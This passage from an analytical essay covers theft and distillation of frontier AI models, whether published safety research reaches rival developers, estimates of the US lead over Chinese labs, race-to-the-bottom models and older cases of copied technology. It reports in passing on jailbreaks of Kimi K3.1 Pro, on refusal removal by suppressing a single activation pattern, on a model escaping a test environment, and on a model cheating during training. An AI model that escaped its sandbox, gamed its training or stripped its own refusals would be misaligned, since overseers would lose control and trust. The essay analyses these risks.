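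| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The Financial Times reported on December 4, 2026, that security reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 (summarized in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). If that is right, both companies can keep out most criminals but cannot reliably stop a determined government. Anthropic objects that RAND made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems.

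The complaint about the precise rating is fair, since an outsider could easily miss a strong control or a weak one. But it makes little difference to the broader conclusion, because Anthropic says much the same in its August risk report. Anthropic designed its protections against criminal gangs, activists and corporate spies. It treats sophisticated insiders, and state hackers who chain together previously unknown flaws, as "out of scope", and says no frontier developer can yet stop them.

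To reach a higher security level, OpenAI and Anthropic would need to isolate their systems from outside networks, tighten control over suppliers and restrict what employees can reach, says Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies. According to *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026), these measures could slow the development of new models. A developer in a close race therefore has a reason to put them off. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks the companies should be required to do more. The top level is even further away. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is only a first attempt to turn RAND's definition of that level into requirements for a data centre.

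None of these sources estimates the probability that someone will steal a flagship model in a given year. RAND's levels describe who could probably succeed, not who will try. But there are two reasons to think theft is becoming more likely.

Theft is becoming more attractive compared with other ways of copying AI models. According to rud.is, Anthropic expects stricter customer checks and defences against distillation to make stolen weights more valuable, because a stolen copy can be used without those obstacles. Defences against distillation might therefore push some rivals towards theft, which gives them the whole model.

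The other is that hacking takes less human work than it used to. RAND's 2024 budgets are stated in people and months of work, and AI now does some of that work, as Hacktron's use of Claude shows. A gang of ten with a strong model may be able to attempt what used to take a much larger team. Defenders have AI too, so either side could gain more from it. Still, a developer that met level 3 in 2024 and has changed nothing since is probably less safe than that rating implies.

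### Thefts that never become public

The known cases came to light in ways that a competent spy would avoid. According to Ding's indictment, Google learned in late December 2023, about 19 months after his first upload, that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the head of his own company. Earlier that month, Google's investigators had questioned him about a more recent upload, and he told them he wanted a record of his own work. Whoever leaked LLaMA and "miqu" posted them publicly. An outside tip exposed the Mythos contractors, and the public learned of the 2023 intrusion at OpenAI from a newspaper more than a year later.

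An intelligence service that stole a model would try to leave no trace, so it would not present the model to investors or upload it to Hugging Face. If the developer noticed anyway, it might say nothing, as OpenAI did in 2023. A government that discovered the theft might keep it secret to protect its own sources. Public cases therefore overrepresent careless insiders and people who wanted attention, and they probably underrepresent successful state operations.

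How much should the absence of a known flagship theft reassure anyone? Let p be the probability one would have given, before looking at the record, that somebody has stolen a flagship model, and d the chance that such a theft would be public by now. If nothing is public, the probability becomes:

P(stolen, given no public evidence) = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Suppose p is 30%. For a thief who would probably publish or sell the weights, d might be 90%, and the probability falls to about 4%. For a careful state, d might be only 10%, and the probability falls only to 28%. These numbers are invented, but the contrast doesn't depend much on the exact values. We can be fairly confident that no criminal gang is openly selling a flagship model. The record provides very little evidence about whether a government has one.

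Anthropic alleges that Chinese companies bought access to Claude through thousands of fraudulent accounts. They would have had much less reason to do this if they had Claude's weights, which suggests that they did not have them at the time. This is some indirect evidence against widespread theft. An intelligence service could still have the weights and share them with nobody, because giving them to a company would increase the risk of exposure.

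## Whether published safety research makes up the difference

A rival that wants an originator's safety practices may not have to steal them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish papers on how they train models to refuse dangerous requests, documents on how their models should behave, and policies on when to hold a model back. Universities and government institutes publish safety tests and the software to run them. If Moonshot can download all this for free, it may hardly matter that it got none of it from Claude's answers.

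This objection holds only if the safety work is available and the recipient is able to use it and willing to accept the burden of doing so. A good deal of the work is available, and the accused companies can clearly use much of it. The evidence that they are willing is weaker.

### What anyone can download

Published research covers trained behaviour better than the other three layers of safety practice. In 2022 Anthropic published a method called constitutional AI, in which a model criticizes and rewrites its own answers according to a list of written principles. The developer trains the model on the rewritten answers, then has a model judge which of two answers follows the principles better, which replaces a lot of human labelling. OpenAI has published its deliberative alignment method, described earlier. Both companies have also put the documents that describe how their models should behave,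 Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec, into the public domain, so a rival can train on them without permission.

Evaluations are nearly as easy to get. HarmBench, a set of several hundred harmful requests with a program that grades the answers, and Inspect, UK AISI's testing software, are both free. Anthropic gives away Petri, a tool that uses one model to put another through simulated situations and look for misbehaviour. A rival can even get classifiers, since Meta has published the weights of Llama Guard and OpenAI has published the weights of gpt-oss-safeguard, which sorts text by any written policy the user supplies.

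Other safety practices are harder to adopt from published research. A paper can describe account checks, human investigators and the authority to stop a training run, but a company still has to hire the people and give them that authority.

Copying a model doesn't make published safety research harder to get. A company that saved money by distilling Claude could spend some of it on safety training.

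### What the accused companies have done with it

DeepSeek has openly used American safety research. In its December 2024 technical report on V3, it says it used the constitutional AI approach, with V3's own judgments as feedback. For its paper on R1, which *Nature* published in September 2025, it ran six public safety tests, including HarmBench and a set of hostile prompts from Anthropic. In its own service, DeepSeek checks conversations for risky keywords and sends suspicious ones to a second model for review. It published that model's instructions, so other companies that host R1 can build something similar.

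Alibaba has also given away safety tools of its own. In September 2025 it released Qwen3Guard, a family of classifiers that cover 119 languages and dialects. One version checks an answer piece by piece as the model generates it.

China also has a growing number of safety researchers. In July 2025, Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organization, reported in its survey *State of AI Safety in China* that Chinese groups' output of technical papers on frontier AI safety had more than doubled in a year. That month, Concordia and the Shanghai AI Laboratory also published a framework for managing the risks of frontier models, with thresholds much like those in American companies' policies. But much of this work comes from universities and state-backed laboratories, so it is better evidence that China has the skills than that Moonshot or MiniMax applies them.

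Running a public test is also easier than deciding what to test for. Kimi K3.1 Pro refuses nearly all direct requests for help with an attack, but *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* reports that testers got around its refusals. Researchers had been publishing work on bypasses of that general kind for at least two years. Moonshot's engineers could have read the papers, but someone still had to think of testing for the weakness and persuade the company to fix it before the release.

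### Nuclear locks that spread and nuclear locks that did not

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has studied how much safety engineering rivals can share through written descriptions. His 2024 article *Keep Your Enemies Safer* compares four cases in which the United States had technology for making nuclear weapons safer or more secure that another nuclear power could have used.

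The best-known example of such technology is the permissive action link, a lock that stops anyone without the right code from arming a weapon. The basic idea is easy to explain, so the Soviet Union learned it in the 1960s from American descriptions alone, and its engineers could work out the rest. Complex devices reached Russia only after the Cold War, through regular contact between engineers. From 1994 to 2005, American and Russian weapons scientists worked together on problems such as storing and monitoring nuclear material.

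China and Pakistan did not get the devices. American and Chinese weapons laboratories began an exchange in 1994, but it ended in 1999, the year a congressional committee accused China in the Cox Report of stealing American nuclear secrets. After 2001, American officials considered helping Pakistan with locks. The New York Times reported in 2007 that Pakistani officials suspected American devices might contain a hidden switch for disabling Pakistan's weapons.

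Ding's explanation is that complex safety technology depends on tacit knowledge, which scientists share only with people they trust. He applied this to AI in an interview with Wang (2025), *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*. He recommended that China and the United States build up contact between their scientists now, so that a framework exists if very powerful AI creates a brief opportunity to cooperate. He also pointed out that the two Cold War rivals built some trust at lower levels while their leaders had very little.

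There are only four cases, and politics could explain the results about as well as contact between engineers does. Russia in the 1990s was short of money and on unusually good terms with Washington, which may have made both the meetings and the transfers possible. The American quarrel with China could likewise have stopped both.

Ding's lesson fits some AI safety work better than the rest. An engineer who downloads Inspect gets a working tool, whereas Soviet engineers got only the idea of a lock for nuclear weapons and had to design their own. So publication alone should spread AI safety tools further than it spread nuclear safety tools.

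Encryption is an encouraging precedent. Around 2000, the US government chose its Advanced Encryption Standard through an open competition, which two Belgian cryptographers won. Anyone could examine the design for hidden weaknesses, which mattered because intelligence agencies have subverted other encryption standards. Today the standard protects most of the world's financial transactions. A recipient who can read the code has little reason to share Pakistan's worry about a hidden switch.

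But most safety tools have to be fitted to a particular model and its users, whereas the encryption standard works the same way on any data. A classifier that works well for a coding service may block half the questions on a site for chemistry students. Petri may flag forty strange conversations, and someone has to work out which ones point to a real problem. Such work is closer to the complex devices in Ding's study. Experienced engineers from Anthropic could help a rival with it, but they would have to see the rival's unreleased model, and the rival would learn a good deal about how Anthropic works. The nuclear laboratories reduced a similar risk by agreeing on security rules in advance and sharing procedures and general techniques instead of specific designs.

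The Chinese case may be the most relevant today, because it suggests that accusations of theft can discourage developers from sharing safety knowledge. An American developer that has accused Alibaba of fraud is unlikely to explain to Alibaba's engineers how its own classifiers fail. This is a drawback of making such accusations, even if they are true and worth making.

### What the originators keep to themselves

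Anthropic has explained in general how its Constitutional Classifiers work. It has good reason to withhold the exact rules, thresholds and training examples, because an attacker could use them to write requests that the classifiers miss. The most sensitive evaluations stay private for similar reasons. A detailed exam on enhancing viruses is somewhat hazardous, and it stops being a useful test once the questions get into a model's training data.

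The same applies to the systems developers use to monitor their own AI agents. A full public description would help human attackers and would probably end up in the training data of later models, which could then learn what the monitors miss.

Developers disclose some incidents, but often late. OpenAI's staff knew about the 2023 break-in more than a year before the public did. Anthropic has admitted that its biology classifiers did not run on contractors' traffic for almost a year, which is a useful warning to any company building similar classifiers. The public hears less about near misses, such as a training run in which a model began to cheat and someone noticed in time. Accounts of near misses would be particularly useful to a recipient that copied its capability and so never had failed runs of its own.

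Some of this unpublished knowledge does pass between competitors. In 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities with one another. The group includes Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, but none of the six accused Chinese companies.

How much the accused companies lose by this depends on how they release their models. A company that runs its model only on its own servers could use a rival's classifier settings and incident reports. A company that publishes its weights could also use them on its own service, but they would have no effect on copies running on other people's machines. The safety of those copies depends mostly on what the developer trained into the model or left out of it, and the public research on that is fairly good.

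### Whether a rival will pay for safety

The published methods have small direct costs by a frontier developer's standards. O'Brien and colleagues filtered their training data with very little extra computing, and a large company can easily afford labelled prompts like those DeepSeek used for R1's safety training.

The bigger drawbacks are commercial. Refusals annoy customers, training a student model on another model's safety examples can make it worse at mathematics, and delaying a release could let competitors get ahead. A safety team also has to win some arguments with the people who want to release the model.

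Some AI companies have signed safety commitments but published little evidence of carrying them out. Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and MiniMax joined later. Signatories promised to publish a policy for handling severe risks before the next summit, in February 2025. In December 2025 the evaluation group METR counted twelve companies with such a policy, not including Zhipu or MiniMax. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu also signed commitments from a Chinese industry alliance in December 2024, which included testing their models for safety, but SemiAnalysis later found few published results.

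The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns for stricter limits on AI, has a panel of experts grade developers in its AI Safety Index. These are the overall grades from the December 2025 edition:

| Developer | Country | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ |
| OpenAI | US | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | UK and US | C |
| xAI | US | D |
| Z.ai | China | D |
| Meta | US | D |
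| DeepSeek | China | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D− |

The grades depend heavily on what companies disclose, so they may understate the work of a company that tests carefully and publishes little. Still, companies' priorities seem to explain the low grades better than the availability of research or the ability to apply it. The American companies xAI and Meta can read every published safety paper, hire in the same cities as Anthropic and OpenAI, and face no export controls, yet they got a D, the same grade as DeepSeek and Z.ai. If availability and ability were the main obstacles, xAI and Meta should have scored much better than the two Chinese companies.

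Regulation can change those priorities. In February 2024, China's information security standards body issued guidance that chatbot providers should keep a bank of at least 500 questions that a model should refuse, and make sure it refuses at least 95% of them. The risks listed in the guidance are mostly political content, discrimination, commercial violations and infringements of people's rights, with much less about weapons. Chinese developers have accordingly become good at restricting political content. They could presumably meet a similar requirement about pathogens if a regulator imposed one and checked compliance.

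### How Moonshot reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability

In late October 2026, Moonshot AI gave up some capability for safety without any known legal requirement to do so. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as Kimi K3 with substantially more post-training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. The model's ability to find and exploit security flaws grew as this training increased.

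According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot traced the increase to security material in the data for mid-training, a stage between pre-training and post-training, and to a set of security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Maier says nobody had deliberately trained the model to hack. That is a generous reading, because someone had included the security tasks, though perhaps to help defenders.

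For the public release, Moonshot removed the security data from both stages and kept the general coding tasks. It then measured the effect with an in-house test built from recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that most servers use. The model receives the source code, a short hint and the compiled program with its usual protections on. It succeeds if it makes the program run code of its choosing within three attempts.

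*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives Moonshot's scores for two other models. The last column of the table shows what each score would mean if the test had 21 tasks.

| Model | Tasks solved | Out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro without the filtering | 90.5% | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% | 17 |
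| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |

All four percentages match a whole number of tasks out of 21, so the test probably had 21 tasks or a multiple of 21. If it had 21, the model completed two fewer tasks with filtering, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

At face value, the filtering helped a little. The released model fails 19% of tasks, twice the unfiltered model's 9.5%. But the extra training raised the score by 57 points over Kimi K3, and the filtering removed fewer than 10 of those points. An attacker can also retry failed tasks. If every task were equally hard and every attempt independent, the released model would need four or five attempts to match the unfiltered model's success rate over three. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so some might take many more attempts or never be solved.

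Moonshot says it aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). It never said it had made the model harmless. Maier adds that, by Moonshot's account, K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. On Moonshot's own test, the filtering lowered the model's score from above that of DeepSeek's open model to just below it.

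This rule is better than none, but it sets no fixed limit. Whenever Anthropic or OpenAI releases a model that is better at hacking, the level of hacking ability that Moonshot allows itself to publish rises too, even though the American companies put classifiers around their models and Moonshot cannot put any around a downloaded copy. Moonshot argues that open models also help defenders, such as people responsible for old software that rarely gets a security review. That is a fair point, and the same skill helps both attackers and defenders. But attackers can start using a new model the day it comes out, while many defenders take months to install a fix.

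It isn't clear why Moonshot did this. A week before the launch, China proposed restricting tools that help find vulnerabilities and banning the export of AI technology for generating malware. Moonshot must have filtered its training data earlier, though it may have known the proposal was coming. It was also under pressure from Washington, and Kimi K3 had attracted scrutiny in August by escaping from a test environment. Or its staff may have thought it was the right thing to do.

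TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that the weights were on Hugging Face by November 5, so outsiders can check the 81%, but they would need the unfiltered version to check the 90.5%. They also don't know how much the filtering reduced ordinary coding ability, which another developer would want to know before copying the method.

It is also unclear how quickly someone could restore the hacking skill. Moonshot filtered only the later stages of training, so whatever Kimi K3 learned about security in pre-training is presumably still in the weights. Researchers cheaply restored filtered knowledge in the small biology models described earlier. Fine-tuning a model with nearly three trillion weights costs far more, but a well-funded group with a collection of exploit tasks could probably undo much of the filtering's effect.

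Even so, Moonshot, which has been accused of copying Claude on a large scale, found a risk in its own model, reduced it somewhat and published the numbers. This is direct evidence that a recipient sometimes adds safety measures of its own. Few developers, American or Chinese, have published a comparison of the same model with and without a safety measure.

### Safety research that also makes models more capable

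Some published safety research has helped rivals build better models. The leading example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed that a program could learn a task, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip, from people's choices between pairs of short video clips. They were trying to solve the safety problem of how to give a machine a goal that nobody can write down precisely.

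Five years later OpenAI applied the method to language models. People preferred the answers of a model trained this way, with 1.3 billion weights, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The method became central to training ChatGPT, and every serious developer now uses some version of it.

Constitutional AI has a similar history. DeepSeek used it for V3 and reported significantly better results in subjective evaluations, which judge answers to questions with no single correct answer. Anthropic says DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, a closely related method in which a model's judgments again serve as the reward. Anthropic had published the general idea behind both methods as a contribution to safety.

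Rivals' uptake of published safety methods is less reassuring than it may seem, because they adopt a method most readily when it also improves the product. With constitutional AI, they can also change the principles to suit themselves. A company that uses it to make answers clearer and more pleasant has adopted a safety technique without necessarily making its model any safer.

Research on the inner workings of models carries a different risk. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open-weight chat models and found that refusal depended largely on a single pattern of internal activity. Suppressing that pattern stopped the models from refusing and did little damage to their other abilities. The finding helped researchers understand why safety training is so fragile, but it also gave people a way to remove refusals with little computing power.

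Tests can be dual-use too. A test like Moonshot's, which automatically checks whether an exploit works, would also provide practice tasks for reinforcement learning, so publishing it would help anyone who wanted to train a model to hack better. Developers can reduce this risk by publishing the results and describing the method while keeping the tasks private.

None of this is a good reason to stop publishing safety research in general. Someone would probably have discovered learning from human feedback without the safety researchers, though perhaps a few years later, and it has been used extensively in safety training. But the risk varies a lot between kinds of work. A more efficient way of training on feedback is valuable even to a rival that doesn't care about safety. A behaviour specification or a set of example refusals is of little use to that rival, so an originator can give those away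 and keep almost all of its lead.

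## How copying shortens the lead that could be spent on safety

An originator whose training method or weights are stolen also loses some of its lead, which gives it time for safety work. If its nearest rival is L months behind, it can spend up to L months testing and repairing a finished model and still release first. If copying saves the rival c months, the originator has at most L − c months for this work, even if every recipient builds excellent safeguards.

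Suppose an originator finishes training a model on January 1, and its nearest rival would finish an equally capable one on September 1. The lead is eight months, and the originator plans to spend six of them on safety. Then the rival copies a training method that saves it three months. The rival will now finish on June 1, so the originator has to cut a month of safety work or release its model after the rival does.

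If the rival instead steals the weights on February 1, the lead shrinks to the time the rival needs to get the model running, perhaps a few weeks. The originator still has five months of safety work to do. The stolen copy predates that work, so it lacks whatever refusals the originator was going to add.

Distillation works differently, because a rival can't collect training data from a new model while the originator keeps it private. But the rival can narrow the gap beforehand by distilling the originator's previous model, and it can catch up sooner by distilling the new one once it is on sale.

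A lead gives outsiders time as well. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in an offline test, Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, by studying security fixes that hadn't reached users yet. Software companies can prepare by delivering fixes faster, but they need warning. They get it in the months between a closed model showing such an ability and an open-weight model matching it. Copying shortens that period whether or not the originator delays a release.

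### How long the lead is now

On Epoch AI's capabilities index, SCSP gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, 163 points and Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July, 158. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the five-point gap represents roughly 4.3 months of progress (5 / 14 × 12).

Comparing dates is another way to measure the gap. Kimi K3 scored 157.3 points in Epoch AI's September data. The first American model to score higher was GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI released 4.4 months before Kimi K3. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 points out that counting from the next model up underestimates the gap, because scores rise in jumps. Counting from the last record-holder that scored below Kimi K3 gives 5.3 months. scaling01 prefers trend lines, and counting from the day Epoch AI's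 trend line reached Kimi K3's score gives 5.1 months.

CAISI uses its own tests, some of them unpublished. It found Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which makes the lead about six months. Epoch AI's estimate was four months, but most of the difference probably comes from the choice of Chinese model, since Epoch AI used Kimi K3, which was better than GLM-5.2. On Epoch AI's index, GLM-5.2 scores 152.0, which an American model first passed nearly seven months earlier.

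The developers' own claims make the lead look much shorter. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability, which would put it at most two months behind. But GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's unpublished software test.

UK AISI found that the lead over open-weight models in hacking had shrunk to between four and seven months, from six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a later figure, for GLM-5.3.

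| Source | Models | Ability | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese models, 2023 to 2025 | General | 7 on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models since January 2026 | General | 4 on average |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 |
| Epoch AI | Kimi K3 | General | 4 to 5, from its scores |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
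| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

These estimates are rough. Epoch AI's 90% range for Kimi K3 is five points wide, as wide as the gap. The gap in points also may not match the lag in time. The open-weight models in the table were eight points behind on average, which would be nearly seven months at 14 points a year, but Epoch AI puts their lag at four months.

Claude Fable 5.2, a newer American model, scored 174 in November, above Epoch AI's trend. Bogaart and colleagues note that Epoch AI had just changed its scoring method, but this moved scores by only about a point. The gap with Kimi K3 is now 16 points, or about 14 months of progress. Measured by dates, it is eight months, since GPT-5.4 Pro passed Kimi K3's score in March. Both estimates are probably too high because they ignore everything Chinese developers have released since July, including Kimi K3.1 Pro. Even so, the lead may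 have grown. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that export controls and the crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

All of this applies only to models that outsiders can test, and developers may have better ones in-house. Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview scored 57% on ExploitBench in CAISI's testing, while the best publicly released model CAISI tested scored 41%. A thief inside Anthropic's network could therefore erase a longer lead than the one between publicly released models.

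A single company's lead over its American competitors is much shorter. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro held the record on Epoch AI's index for 16 days in 2025, until OpenAI released o3. Gemini 3 Pro held it for 23 days later that year. In October 2026, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models were tied for first place.

Competition among American companies weakens the lead argument considerably. Anthropic can't spend a four-month lead over Moonshot on safety if OpenAI is three weeks behind and doesn't wait too. Copying by Chinese companies takes away time for safety only if the American companies would have used that time for safety, and they would probably need an agreement or a law to do so.

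### A mathematical model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of how competition affects safety, in which n teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

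A team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. Here e is the enmity between teams. If e = 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A high µ means that skill matters more than cutting corners.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by dropping its own safety just below s − Δ, so winning is worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The second team therefore stays out as long as s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader chooses the safest level that keeps the second team out:

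Leader's safety = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1

This puts the argument about the lead into an equation. With enmity e = 1 and a lead of 0.6, the risk of disaster is 40%. If copying halves the lead, the risk rises to 70%. If theft removes the lead entirely, the leader takes no precautions and disaster is certain, which is obviously too extreme as a prediction. When enmity is low, a leader can lose some of its lead without adding risk. For example, with e = 0.25, it is completely safe at a lead of either 0.6 or 0.3.

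Armstrong and colleagues' most surprising result is that knowing more about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. The table shows the safety level and resulting risk of disaster in each case for two teams, calculated from their formulas.

| What each team knows | Winner's safety, up to 1 | Risk when e = 1 and µ = 2 | Risk when e = 0.2 and µ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | µ / (en) | 0% | 0% |
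| Only its own capability, x | x / (en − e + 1) | 33% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | Δ / e | 42% | 35% |

With high enmity, learning the rival's capability raises the risk from 33% to 42%. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when that capability is low, and a low-capability team seldom wins. When everyone's capability is public, even a very capable leader takes risks if the second team is close behind. In the last column, where enmity is low and skill matters little, full information instead makes the race safer, because teams that know only their own capability all take risks.

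Theft mainly reduces Δ, but a spy also learns how far the originator has got, which moves the race towards the bottom row of the table, though only for the spy's team. Copying can also bring more teams into contention. If everyone's capability is public and e and µ are both 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 67% to 83%.

The model has one race and one winner, whereas the record on Epoch AI's index has changed hands repeatedly. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that the model also assumes a disaster hurts every team equally. This may be reasonable for a loss of control over AI, but most victims of a cyberattack are not AI companies. A developer that bears little of the harm has even less reason to be careful.

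*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a different model to argue that when the winner gains a large advantage, the players race no matter how big the shared catastrophe would be. Their fear of coming second reduces the value of waiting. Theft should make this worse, because a developer that waits is then more likely to come second.

None of these models can be used to estimate how much a month of lead is worth in practice, because nobody has measured anything like e or µ for real companies. They do show that the effect of copying depends on how much the competitors mind losing.

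### Whether developers spend their leads on safety

The lead argument also assumes that developers would use the extra time for safety. The longest lead in Epoch AI's data since 2023 gives this some support. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, and it says it spent six months making the model safer. No other company's model passed GPT-4 on Epoch's index until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, almost a year after the release. So OpenAI had plenty of time and used a fair amount of it for safety, though it was also turning GPT-4 into a product during those months.

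Other delays had less to do with a lead. OpenAI held back the largest version of GPT-2 for nine months in 2019 because it worried about misuse. Anthropic's six-month delay of the first Claude shows that a developer can wait longer than its lead lasts if it accepts coming second.

Recent waits have mostly been shorter or only partial. OpenAI's halt to reinforcement learning in 2026 lasted two weeks. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, which cost it sales but didn't require it to stop research. Between September 2024 and June 2026, thirteen models in turn held the record on Epoch AI's index, a new record every 53 days on average. This pace doesn't suggest that companies regularly use four months of lead for safety, though the dates don't show how long each company had tested its model beforehand, and much safety work happens during training.

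In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. TIME reported that Anthropic still promises a delay under the revised policy, but only if its leaders think both that the company is ahead and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Copying could therefore remove Anthropic's obligation to delay by eliminating its lead. The change is also evidence that Anthropic was unwilling to stop alone.

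In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed a law that would address part of this problem. It would require all American frontier developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, so OpenAI couldn't gain on Anthropic by skipping the wait. Their combined lead over China would then matter a great deal.

A wait of two to three months uses between half and three-quarters of a four-month lead, or between a third and half of a six-month one. If copying cut the lead to two months, even the shorter wait would use all of it. Two 90-day waits would use all of a six-month lead unless the developers regained some of it in between. The wait also restricts what the originator does with its own model, so if the originator sold the model during those months, a Chinese developer could distill it or use it for research while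 the originator's own researchers could not.

The proposal suggests that at least one leading developer would use a lead to work on safety if its competitors had to do the same. It is still only a proposal, and Amodei opposes a general pause. If Chinese models do fall nine months behind, American developers will have more room to delay releases, and their release dates should give some idea of whether they do.

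### When fear of copying speeds up the race

People who want to go faster can also use the threat of theft to argue that, if a rival is going to copy the technology, the originator should stay as far ahead as possible. Supporters of racing see the contest as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other side does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this, arguing that racing sacrifices safety and makes the other side more likely to race.

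Copying is another reason to doubt that speed helps. Suppose a rival does no research of its own and matches each of the originator's models four months after release. If the originator releases a model in January, its lead lasts until May. If it rushes and releases the model the previous November, its lead ends in March. The lead is still four months, but both sides get the more powerful model two months earlier, with less safety work behind it.

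By the same reasoning, the originator loses less by waiting. If it holds its model back until April, this rival has to wait until August, because it has nothing new to copy in the meantime. The delay therefore doesn't shorten the originator's lead.

Real rivals depend only partly on copying. Fedasiuk expects that stopping distillation would only slow Chinese progress, so Chinese developers would keep gaining while the originator delayed a release. If half of a rival's progress depended on the originator's releases, a 90-day delay would shorten the originator's lead by about 45 days. This argument fails if a thief can take unreleased weights, and delaying the release then leaves a finished model exposed for longer. Rushing doesn't solve this problem either, because a faster developer has more dangerous weights on its servers before its security is ready.

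Copying could also make racing less attractive. A company that expects rivals to match its model within four months can charge high prices for only four months, so it has less to gain from being first. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this would act like a fall in enmity, because losing the race is less bad for a team that can copy the winner's success. If copying halves the lead from 0.6 to 0.3 but also halves enmity (e) from 1 to 0.5, the leader's safety stays at 0.6.

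Nobody seems to have tested whether this happens with AI companies, and the effect could be the opposite. A company with only four months to earn back its costs may hurry to release its model and skip some testing. The prospect of being copied hasn't visibly discouraged investment. Bogaart and colleagues report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and that 72% of the world total since 2022 has gone to the United States. That prospect also does little to reduce competition among the American companies, where the leads are shortest.

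## Older cases of technology copied with and without its safety engineering

Nobody has publicly traced an accident to a stolen frontier model, so people who worry about one often argue from older technology. Copied machines and chemicals have accident records, some of them long. For each of six cases, the table summarizes what the recipient obtained, what safety knowledge it lacked, what happened, and whether the missing knowledge was the reason.

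| Case | What the recipient had | What it lacked | What happened | Did the gap cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwanese capacitors, about 1999 to 2007 | A stolen formula, according to press reports | Stabilising additives | Parts burst in a great many computers | Yes, but nobody has proved the theft |
| Soviet plutonium, from 1948 | Published and stolen accounts of the American project | Some measurements; trained operators | Very high radiation doses, fatal accidents | In part |
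| Windscale, Britain, 1957 | Wartime experience in the American project | A full understanding of irradiated graphite | A reactor fire | In part |
| Soviet Tu-4 bomber, from 1947 | Three complete American B-29s | The manufacturer's help | No disaster known to come from the copying | Not applicable |
| Chinese high-speed rail, 2011 | Licensed foreign trains | The inner workings of some components | A collision that killed 40 people | Not according to the official findings |
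| Chinese airliners and nuclear power | Purchased and licensed machines, with support | Little | A very good recent record | Not applicable |

### The capacitors that burst

In the early 2000s, capacitors on computer circuit boards began to bulge, leak and sometimes burst. These capacitors smooth the power supply to a chip, and they contain aluminium foil and a liquid called an electrolyte. Some manufacturers had started using electrolytes with a lot of water, which perform well. But water corrodes aluminium and releases hydrogen, so these electrolytes need additives that protect the metal and absorb the gas.

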